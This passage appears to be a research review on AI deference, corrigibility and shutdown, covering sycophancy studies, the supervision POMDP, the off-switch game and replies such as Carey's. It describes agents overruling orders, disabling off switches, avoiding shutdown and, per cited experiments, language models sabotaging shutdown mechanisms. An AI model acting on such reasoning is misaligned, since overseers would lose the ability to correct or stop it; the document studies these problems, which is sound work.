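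This makes sycophancy hard to remove without making a model stubborn. In another test, half the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's answer in 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted them in 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would therefore do better in a test with only mistaken users, and Sonnet 5 in one with only reliable corrections. Telling the models not to give in to the user also made them less likely to accept corrections from credible sources.

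Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when someone supplied real evidence. Training it on both skills reduced the problem but did not remove it.

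*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for six ways of making models resist a group of mistaken peers. Models resisted best when they could check the answer themselves, which suggests giving them a way to check rather than another instruction to resist.

Questioning a model's answer, even without giving a reason, can help if the model has room to check it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told Qwen3-4B, a small open model, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

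If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, a challenge raises its accuracy only if

$$\text{initial accuracy} < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

With long replies, Qwen3-4B had an initial accuracy of 66% and a limit of 76%. A model that corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers at the same rates, but started at 80%, would lose about two points because it would start with fewer mistakes and more right answers. More accurate models therefore have to be more selective about changing their answers.

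Larger models also differ from smaller ones in whether they check their work. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested models on arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when the user did not push back, and in 70% to 91% for most of the polite wordings of pushback tested. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

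Huang and Zhang also found that no single influence weight describes how a model responds to a user. They gave ten models short moral dilemmas, then either stated the opposite verdict or challenged the model's verdict without offering another. How much a model moved under the first kind of pushback barely predicted how much it moved under the second. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

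### Rating a source and using the rating

In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the prompt stated or implied how reliable the source was. Models do much worse when they have to judge reliability themselves. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, for numbers such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year. They then told each model that a named news outlet had reported a certain figure, and recorded its new answer.

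The size of the change in a model's answer correlated only weakly with the outlet's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). In 20.1% of trials the model kept a wrong answer, in 22.1% it moved a wrong answer further from the truth, and in 8.2% it abandoned a right answer. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim would bring their answers closer to the truth, but no better at accounting for the outlet's reliability.

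Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outlets' measured reliability, so they were somewhat informative about which outlets to trust. But the amount a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.46 with its own ratings. Even an ideal model would not reach 1, because the right change also depends on how sure the model is and how far the claim is from its own answer. Still, the models had useful estimates that they barely used until they were prompted to give them.

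Jiang and Efroni (2026) found in *BayesBench* that larger models were better at inferring a hidden fact from a series of clues, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next.

### Following advice that the agent rates as harmful

The gap between estimating and acting matters more when a model carries out tasks than when it answers questions. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six models as agents: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download among websites that spread viruses, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. An advisor model, GPT-5, had the solution and gave them advice meant either to help or to mislead.

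Without advice, the agents solved 71.2% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, and malicious advice lowered it to 30.6%. Agents that did well alone were not significantly better at resisting bad advice.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the advisor naively, even though they could judge its suggestions. The averages support this, but they do not prove that each agent recognized malicious advice every time. Opus 4.8 gave malicious advice an average rating of only −0.17, and the website task had just four versions.

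The simpler of the two remedies, warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative, raised the success rate by 18.1 percentage points under malicious advice but lowered it by 15.6 points under helpful advice.

The other remedy takes the decision away from the model that reads the advice. One query extracts the recommended action, another rates that action without access to the advisor's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then combines the results, comparing τ, the agent's estimated success rate without advice, with λ, a running estimate of how useful the advisor is. When the recommended action differs from the agent's own choice, the agent follows the advice only if λ is greater than τ.

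At the researchers' settings, λ starts at 0.5. After a first rating of *v*, it becomes 0.5 + *v*²/4 if *v* is positive and 0.5 − *v*²/4 if *v* is negative. An agent with a τ of 0.67 therefore follows a first piece of advice only if it rates the action above about 0.82. The average rating of helpful advice was 0.92 in the coding task but 0.65 in the shopping task, so agents using the formula should accept most good advice about code and reject most good advice about shopping. The results are consistent with this. With helpful advice, these agents solved 83.3% of the coding tasks, compared with 66.7% without advice, and 71.7% of the shopping tasks, compared with 67.8% without it.

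Across all three tasks, the formula raised the success rate under malicious advice from 30.6% to 66.9% but lowered it under helpful advice from 91.1% to 73.9%. Both rates with the formula are close to the 71.2% the agents achieved alone, so it protected them mostly by making them ignore the advisor. If all failures are equally harmful, an agent does better overall without the formula when more than about two thirds of its advisors are helpful.

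## When the human knows the goal and the agent must infer it

An agent that learns from a reward can defer less as its own choices improve. If only the human knows what counts as success, the agent has no reward to learn from and must infer the goal. Milli and colleagues prove that such an agent can do better than obeying every order if its model of the human is correct, and show that it can do worse if the model is wrong.

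### Orders as evidence about the goal

In their model, the supervision POMDP, the human orders an action at every step and the agent then decides whether to carry it out or do something else. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here it can't see the goal.) Human and agent share the same reward, which is a weighted sum of features of the action:

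$$R(s,a) = \theta_1\,\phi_1(s,a) + \theta_2\,\phi_2(s,a) + \dots$$

For a delivery robot, φ₁ might be how fast a route is and φ₂ how quiet it is. The robot can observe both, but only the human knows the weights θ, which express how much each feature matters.

The human tends to order better actions more often:

$$P(\text{order } a) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a;\theta)/\beta\big)$$

Q is the long-run value of the action under the true weights, and β is the human's rationality parameter. When β is close to 0, the human nearly always orders the best action, and when β is very large, the orders are almost random. The agent infers the weights that would explain the orders, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. For most of their results, Milli and colleagues assume that the agent's action does not affect the next situation, so Q is the immediate reward.

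Obedience is the probability that the agent does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the expected reward of the agent's action minus the expected reward of the ordered action. A blindly obedient agent has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so an agent must sometimes disobey to get more expected reward than it would by following orders.

### An order worth overruling

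Suppose a delivery robot passes many junctions, each with one fast exit and one quiet exit. Its owner cares about either speed or quiet, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. The exit the owner prefers is worth 1 point and the other is worth 0. If β is 0.72, the owner orders the preferred exit 80% of the time, so each order multiplies the odds of the goal it favors by 4, as would a label from a trainer with C = 0.8.

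The first two orders are for the fast exit, which makes the odds 16 to 1 that the owner cares about speed. The third order is for the quiet exit. The robot counts it as evidence too, so the odds drop to 4 to 1. The robot can expect 0.2 points if it obeys and 0.8 if it takes the fast exit. It should therefore overrule the order, which was probably a slip.

In this model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which a fixed C can't express. If the preferred exit at the third junction were worth 3 points instead of 1, the owner would order the wrong one only once in 65 times. An order for the quiet exit would then divide the odds by 64, leaving them at 4 to 1 in favour of quiet, so the robot should obey.

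### Why overruling pays on average

The argument that an agent should decide for itself rests on four premises:

1. The agent knows how probable each set of weights was before the first order.
2. It knows how the human's orders depend on the weights, including the value of β.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every order and takes the action with the highest expected reward.
4. The ordered action is always one of its options.

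If the agent's beliefs about the weights and the human are right, its estimates of expected reward are too. The agent can always choose the ordered action, so it chooses a different one only if that action's expected reward is at least as high. The autonomy advantage is therefore zero or positive at every step.

This guarantee holds on average, but individual decisions can still be wrong. The delivery robot overrules the third order in 16% of cases. It corrects a slip in 12.8% of all cases and rejects a correct order in the other 3.2%, because the first two orders were both slips. Its choices are right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if it always obeyed.

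Milli and colleagues also prove that blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human never makes a mistake, every order so far, including the latest, is the best one under all the weights still possible, so the agent should obey. If the human does make mistakes, the agent eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise some of those mistakes. Until then, even a perfectly informed agent may obey every order, as the delivery robot does with the first two.

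With any method whose estimate converges to the true weights, the agent eventually gains the largest possible advantage and obeys only optimal orders. For the delivery robot, obedience falls to 80% and the advantage rises to 0.2 points per junction.

A noisier human leaves more room for improvement, but each of their orders contains less information. The table compares the owner in the example with one who orders the preferred exit only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 2.5.

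| Order | Autonomy advantage, owner right 80% of the time | Autonomy advantage, owner right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| 5th | 0.142 | 0.083 |
| 17th | 0.197 | 0.201 |
| In the limit | 0.200 | 0.400 |

Until about the 17th order, the robot gains more from its independence with the more reliable owner, but after that it gains more with the less reliable one.

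### Giving the human the benefit of the doubt

Full Bayesian inference can be very slow in complex tasks. A faster method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable and ignores the agent's prior beliefs. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the designer sets a generous limit on the size of the weights, an agent using this method follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. No other agent that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to the first order.

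A Bayesian agent may overrule even the first order. If the delivery robot had started with odds of 10 to 1 that its owner cared about speed, one order for the quiet exit would reduce the odds only to 10 to 4, and the robot would still take the fast exit. That is the right choice if the initial odds were correct, but if the designer only guessed them, the robot is overruling its owner because of that guess.

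Some orders call for an action that is never the single best one, whatever the weights on the features. Milli and colleagues give an example in which three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of two features. Depending on the weights, the first is best, the last is best, or all three are equally good. An agent that assumes these are the only features will not follow an order to take the middle action, although the human may have a good reason for the order.

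Their simulations used maximum likelihood, with ten actions and ten features. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, drew new features from the same distribution at every step, and usually set β to 2. Over 100 steps, the agent's advantage rose towards its maximum while its obedience fell towards the probability that an order was optimal. In a second simulation, they varied β from 1 to 10 and ran the agent for up to 500 steps. The advantage again ended up higher with noisier humans but took longer to reach that level.

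### A wrong estimate of the human's rationality

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the agent models the human correctly. A wrong value of β may do no harm, depending on how the agent estimates the weights θ. The formula for the orders contains only the ratio θ/β, so if the agent assumes twice the true β, its maximum likelihood estimate of every weight also doubles. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which action has the highest reward, so the agent acts exactly as it would with the correct β.

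The Bayesian agent does not have this protection, because β determines how strongly the orders count against its initial beliefs. Suppose the delivery robot starts with odds of 10 to 1 for speed and receives two orders for the quiet exit. If it assumes that its owner is right 80% of the time, the orders divide the odds by 16 and the robot takes the quiet exit. If it assumes 60%, they divide the odds by only 2.25 and the robot keeps to the fast route. Milli and colleagues suggest that the theoretically optimal agent may be the wrong one to build, because an approximation that needs less computation is less affected by errors in β.

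Later research extends the result to tasks with many steps. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that models the human as noisily rational ranks all policies correctly even if it has the wrong β. The scale of the weights matters again if the agent acts with some randomness, since larger weights then make its choices less random. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues study this case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their guarantees still hold if the assumed level of randomness is wrong, but with an added error proportional to the human's suboptimality.

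### Missing and superfluous features

An agent does much worse when it lacks a feature that the human cares about. Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares about speed but also wants the robot to avoid freshly mopped floors, and the robot has no feature for wet floors. After ten orders for the fast exit, the robot's odds for speed are about a million to one. When the owner then orders the quiet exit because the other corridor is wet, the odds are still about 260,000 to 1, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and drives over the wet floor. It will do this every time, because it discards the order's information about the floor, which it couldn't get any other way.

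Milli and colleagues simulated agents with between 1 and 20 features when the human cared about 10. Agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning blind obedience would have been better. Agents with extra features obeyed more than an agent with the correct features and still gained from their independence. With enough orders, they can learn that the weights on the extra features are zero.

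A rough calculation shows how much an agent can lose by missing features. In these simulations, an agent that knew all ten weights would earn about 4.7 points per step, and an agent that obeys the human earns a little over 3. An agent that sees only one feature can earn at most about 1.2, even if it knows that feature's weight exactly, so it loses about two points per step by not obeying. With five features it can earn at most about 3.3, roughly as much as by obeying. In this set-up, an agent needs to see more than half of the features the human cares about before it can gain much by disobeying.

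Extra features make the agent more obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure should include too many features rather than too few. However, the agent then takes longer to learn which orders are mistakes.

### Obeying until the model has passed a test

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the agent to detect that it lacks features. The agent obeys every order during a burn-in period. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. With the right features, a maximum likelihood agent should almost always pass, because it obeys the first order it receives whenever some weights can explain that order. If the share of orders that pass is clearly below one, the agent concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then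 on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates.

In the simulations, the burn-in period lasted ten orders. The agent that tested its model did better than the one that did not when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Obeying temporarily does not reduce the advantage the agent can eventually reach.

The test works best when there are many actions and few features. With ten actions and one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores can ever be best, so most orders from a human who cares about ten things will fail. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so every order passes. This does little harm here because an agent that lacks one feature in ten still does better than the human. But at a junction with two exits, a single feature on which they differ is enough to explain any order, so the delivery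 robot would pass the test every time and keep driving over wet floors.

An agent can avoid this weakness by checking how well one goal explains all the orders together. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates the human's rationality along with the goal. If the human appears to act almost at random under every goal the robot can represent, the robot infers that it doesn't understand what the human wants. It then gives way when the human pushes its arm but doesn't learn from the push.

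Twelve people tested this method by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they wanted to change. In those tasks, the robot that estimated rationality ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that assumed a fixed value. In the other half, where the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly.

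The method can fail if a feature the robot lacks is correlated with one it has. In an earlier test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some also kept it away from a laptop on the table, and from such a demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The researchers add that if a robot can represent very many goals, one of them will explain almost any single correction, so the robot needs many varied corrections to notice a problem. Giving the agent extra features therefore makes it harder to detect that one is missing.

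### Errors the agent cannot test for

Carey (2017) replies to Milli and colleagues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, arguing that their guarantee fails when people most need it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows.) People order a shutdown to stop a system that has gone wrong, and that system's beliefs about the reward may be wrong too.

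Carey illustrates this with a game in which a safe action is worth 1 point and a risky action is worth either 2 points or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which one applies. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent computes +54 instead of −50. This faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human orders, and so loses 50 points in 5% of all games. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6 points.

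Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to lose points by obeying. If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the agent disobeys. The result then averages 0.9 points. But the faulty agent will take a path on which nobody can give the shutdown order, if one is available.

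Carey also describes a case in which a faulty agent passes the burn-in test. Suppose an agent's program treats two different actions as one, and the agent always carries out the worse of the two. During burn-in, it sees the human order this "single" action every time, predicts the orders perfectly, and passes the test. It then carries out the worse action forever, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

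The problem extends beyond this artificial example, because a test that uses the agent's own description of the world can't detect a mistake in that description. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether this kind of conditional obedience is desirable or a flaw. Milli and colleagues themselves recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

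### Humans who are not just noisy

An agent that models people as noisily rational assumes that they know the value of every action and occasionally pick a worse one. Real people also make systematic mistakes. If the delivery robot's owner wants quiet but wrongly believes that the fast corridor is the quiet one, the owner will consistently order the robot to take it, and the robot will conclude that the owner strongly prefers speed.

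*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. An agent that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In experiments with several kinds of irrationality, this wrong assumption made inference of the goal far worse than the irrationality itself did. Agents that knew what kind of mistakes the person made could often infer the goal well, sometimes better than they could from a rational person.

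Researchers disagree about how worrying such errors are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses a human whose biases affect exactly the actions the agent happened to observe. They also show that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if the human's choices respond to the reward in a regular way. For example, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. In simulations and in a test with data from people playing a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

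Skalse and Abate are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two sets of numbers, and that two reward functions can be close by this measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. When they instead compare how reward functions rank policies, they find that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can cause very large errors in the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead.

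An agent that assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge how much a person values one reward relative to another. Suppose a person takes 5 points now instead of 10 points in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later reward is worth only 3.3 points to them now, so the choice is rational. An agent that assumes a factor of 0.99 concludes that the later reward is unlikely to be worth more than 5.3 points before discounting. A wrong β, by contrast, scales both rewards equally. Milli and colleagues' result about β is therefore correct but covers one of the least harmful errors an agent can make, and their one-step setting has no discounting.

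More recent work aims to rely less on a fixed model of the human. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using data from people doing tasks whose rewards are known. An agent could then learn people's systematic mistakes from data, but the designer would need enough of these tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers humans who are still learning a task. Their early choices may be weak evidence of what they want, because they do not yet know which actions lead to it.

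Even when people state their goals, an agent still needs to infer what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wanted an AI agent to make risky choices on their behalf. About half of them conveyed their preferences better through their own past choices than through written instructions. A quarter did better with instructions, and the method made no difference for the rest. The agent needed to observe only two choices to match people's decisions as often as it did with instructions.

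### Reading an action as a message

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose their actions partly to inform it. The robot can take those actions literally, as attempts to complete the task, or as deliberate signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot that takes actions literally can be impossible to correct in time, even if the human makes no mistakes.

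In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, starting with one block on top of another. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants A must place a block at the side, while one who wants B does so half the time, so a block at the side doubles the odds for A. If the robot started out more than two thirds sure of B, it still thinks B more likely and puts its own block on top, and a human who wants A can't prevent this.

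A robot that reads the human's actions as signals infers that a human who wanted B would have put a block on top to make that goal obvious. It therefore takes a block at the side as a clear sign of A, whatever it believed before.

This reading is risky if the human isn't trying to send a signal. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that literal interpretation is more robust when the robot doesn't know whether the human is signalling, and their experiments with human data support this. Suppose 20% of people want A. The literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time with either kind of human. The robot that looks for signals makes no mistakes with people who are signalling, but with people who aren't, it builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, because it fails whenever someone who wants B happens to start at the side.

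Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the example, someone who wants B and gets the wrong shape from this robot can put a block on top next time. Someone who wants A can't influence a literal robot with any first move. So the literal robot makes fewer mistakes with people who don't know how it works, but the robot that looks for signals is easier for people who understand it to correct.

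### What the one-step setting leaves out

In Milli and colleagues' main results, each situation is independent of the one before, so wrongly overruling an order reduces the reward only at that step. In practice a single mistake can have far worse effects, so an incorrect model can do much more harm than it did in the simulations.

Some problems with disobedience arise only over several steps. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model a person with a guide dog. The person knows which actions lead to the goal but can't tell which of the others are harmful, and the guide can refuse any order. The guide earns a point for refusing a harmful order, loses one for refusing a harmless one and gets nothing for reaching the goal. It may therefore prefer to stay in what they call a safety trap. This is a set of states where the guide can keep refusing harmful orders forever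 but no harmless action leads to the goal.

Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path exists, a person who plays well can still reach the goal, because the guide loses points by refusing harmless orders. They assume the guide never mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one and that the surroundings don't change. The trap also depends on the guide and the person having different rewards. An agent that shares the human's reward has no reason to stay in a trap, but it could still enter one by following an order that looks harmless at that step.

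The human in the one-step setting gives the same kind of orders whether or not the agent obeys. A real person might react to being overruled by repeating the order, exaggerating it, or giving up on orders. An agent that treats each reaction as independent evidence would then misjudge what the person wants. The agent in this model also has to act immediately after each order, so it can't explain its doubts and wait for the human to confirm.

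## Waiting for human approval when each side may know more

An agent can often announce an action and wait for the human to approve or veto it, instead of obeying or overruling the human at once. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that shares the human's goal gains by waiting.

### Act, stop or wait

The agent has one possible action, and only the human knows what it is worth. The agent moves first. It can act immediately, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches the agent off.

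Suppose the action is worth 10 points with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5, and −10 points otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. An agent that acts immediately expects 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. An agent that waits gains 10 points if the human approves a good action and loses 10 if the human approves a bad one, so it expects

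$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e$$

Waiting is better if 10*p* − 10*e* is more than 20*p* − 10, which simplifies to *e* < 1 − *p*. The agent's error rate when it acts is 1 − *p*, so it should wait only for a human who errs less often than it does. The table shows how many points the agent gains by waiting instead of acting.

| Agent's confidence *p* | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time |
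|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that an agent certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for a human who sometimes errs.

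The simple threshold assumes that a bad action loses as much as a good one gains. If a good action gains 10 points and a bad one loses 100, an agent that is 95% sure its action is good should wait for approval from anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

For a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from waiting. The agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

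$$\text{gain from waiting} = \sigma^2 \times \text{responsiveness} - |\mu| \times P(\text{override})$$

Responsiveness is how much the human's probability of approving an action rises, on average, for each extra point the action is worth. An override is a decision that differs from what the agent would have done alone. If the human pressed the switch at random, responsiveness would be zero and only the loss would remain, so the agent would gain nothing by leaving the switch working. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's use of the switch would have little to do with how well it was driving.

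A designer could make an agent wait for approval more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But in simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* similarly describes how an agent that is too uncertain will nearly always wait and be too inefficient to be useful.

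### When the agent has learned enough

As an agent keeps learning about the human, it moves down the table and loses its reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others raised this problem, called fully updated deference, as an objection to the idea that uncertainty about human preferences will keep an agent under control. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, to the research group of Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors.

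The problem can arise before the agent has finished learning. Suppose it is 70% sure that its action is good and the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting is worth 6 points and acting 4. If the agent could also disable the switch, watch the human for a few months and then judge the action itself with a 5% error rate, that would be worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 points. It would therefore disable the switch now because it expects to know better later. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the agent's only further source of information, but they acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide.

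If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the human also gets 6.5 points instead of 6. Adam Gleave makes a similar point in a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), saying that if the agent has learned a person's preferences perfectly, it may be fine for it to stop deferring. The danger is that the agent may be certain but wrong. In Gleave's example, an agent is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the agent may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

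An agent can also be too certain because of how it learns. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the agent a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The agent estimates the human's preferences from these choices, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask the human.

In 1,000 simulations, agents learned from 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the human. Three agents that also estimated their own uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though some used much cruder approximations than others. The agent that never deferred had learned from the same 30 choices, but its method didn't account for uncertainty about the preferences.

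A human can also look less reliable because of the choices they are asked to make. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who has to pick one of two options that they can't compare. The person may choose differently the next time, and the agent will mistake this for irrationality and have less reason to defer. Benavoli et al. propose letting people answer that they can't choose.

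*The Specification Trap (2025)* objects that even an agent with well-measured uncertainty is uncertain only about which preferences the human has. The agent assumes that a utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, can represent what the human cares about, so no evidence can make it doubt that assumption.

### Waiting as a safeguard

So far, the agent has waited only when it expected to gain information. A designer may also want the agent to wait as a safeguard against errors it can't detect, and these two reasons can require different behaviour.

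Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its proposed action is good, and the human who must approve it judges wrongly 10% of the time. A good action gains 10 points, a harmful one loses 10, and a blocked one scores 0. By the agent's own estimate, waiting for approval loses 0.9 points on average. But the designer suspects that one system in ten has a hidden fault that makes it propose only harmful actions, with the same 99% confidence. If so, only 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1% of proposals across all systems are good, and the error rate is 10.9%, slightly higher than the human's. Always waiting then averages 7.9 points, and always acting averages 7.8. If harmful actions lose 100 points instead, waiting averages 6.9 and acting −2.0.

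The faulty agent can't make this calculation correctly because it can't tell that it is faulty. Carey therefore concludes that the theorems about the Off-Switch Game are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

Carey considers rewarding an agent for shutting down so that it won't avoid situations in which people can order a shutdown. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when nothing is wrong, which makes it useless. If the reward equals what the agent would have expected to gain by continuing, the agent is indifferent to shutdown, and a trivial advantage can decide what it does. For example, it might dismantle the shutdown button because it has a minor use for the parts. The agent could let the human decide whenever it is exactly indifferent, but it would then be indifferent at every decision where shutdown is possible and would never act on its own judgment.

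*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in itself. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals' weights differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

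In the example with values of 10 and −10, the agent could gain at most 20 points on the task by not waiting. If the designer adds a bonus of *k* for waiting and a penalty of *k* for acting without approval, the difference is 2*k*, so any *k* above 10 makes the agent wait, however sure it is. This works only if the task's value has a known limit. Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter ordering that needs no limit, in which the agent ranks its options first by obedience to a shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

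Benavoli and colleagues also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues showing why such an ordering might be needed. Several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

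Giving waiting strict priority does not guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and benefiting the human are logically independent. An agent that always waits can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions, and it is possible for an agent to do good without ever waiting. Nayebi can guarantee no net harm only by assuming that the human vetoes every action that looks worse than shutdown given the information they have, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

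The agent also has to learn the five goals correctly. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans. This bound helps if the errors are small. But a sign error like the one in Carey's example is large, and in the first goal it would make the agent avoid waiting. Separating the goals reduces the amount of code that has to be correct, which is also the aim of Carey's small shutdown module, but some code still has to be correct.

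*Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* argues that how an agent should respond to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. It also drops a common requirement that the agent never try to cause its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

### When the agent knows things the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The agent and the human still have the same payoff, and the human is still perfectly rational, but each can see something the other can't.

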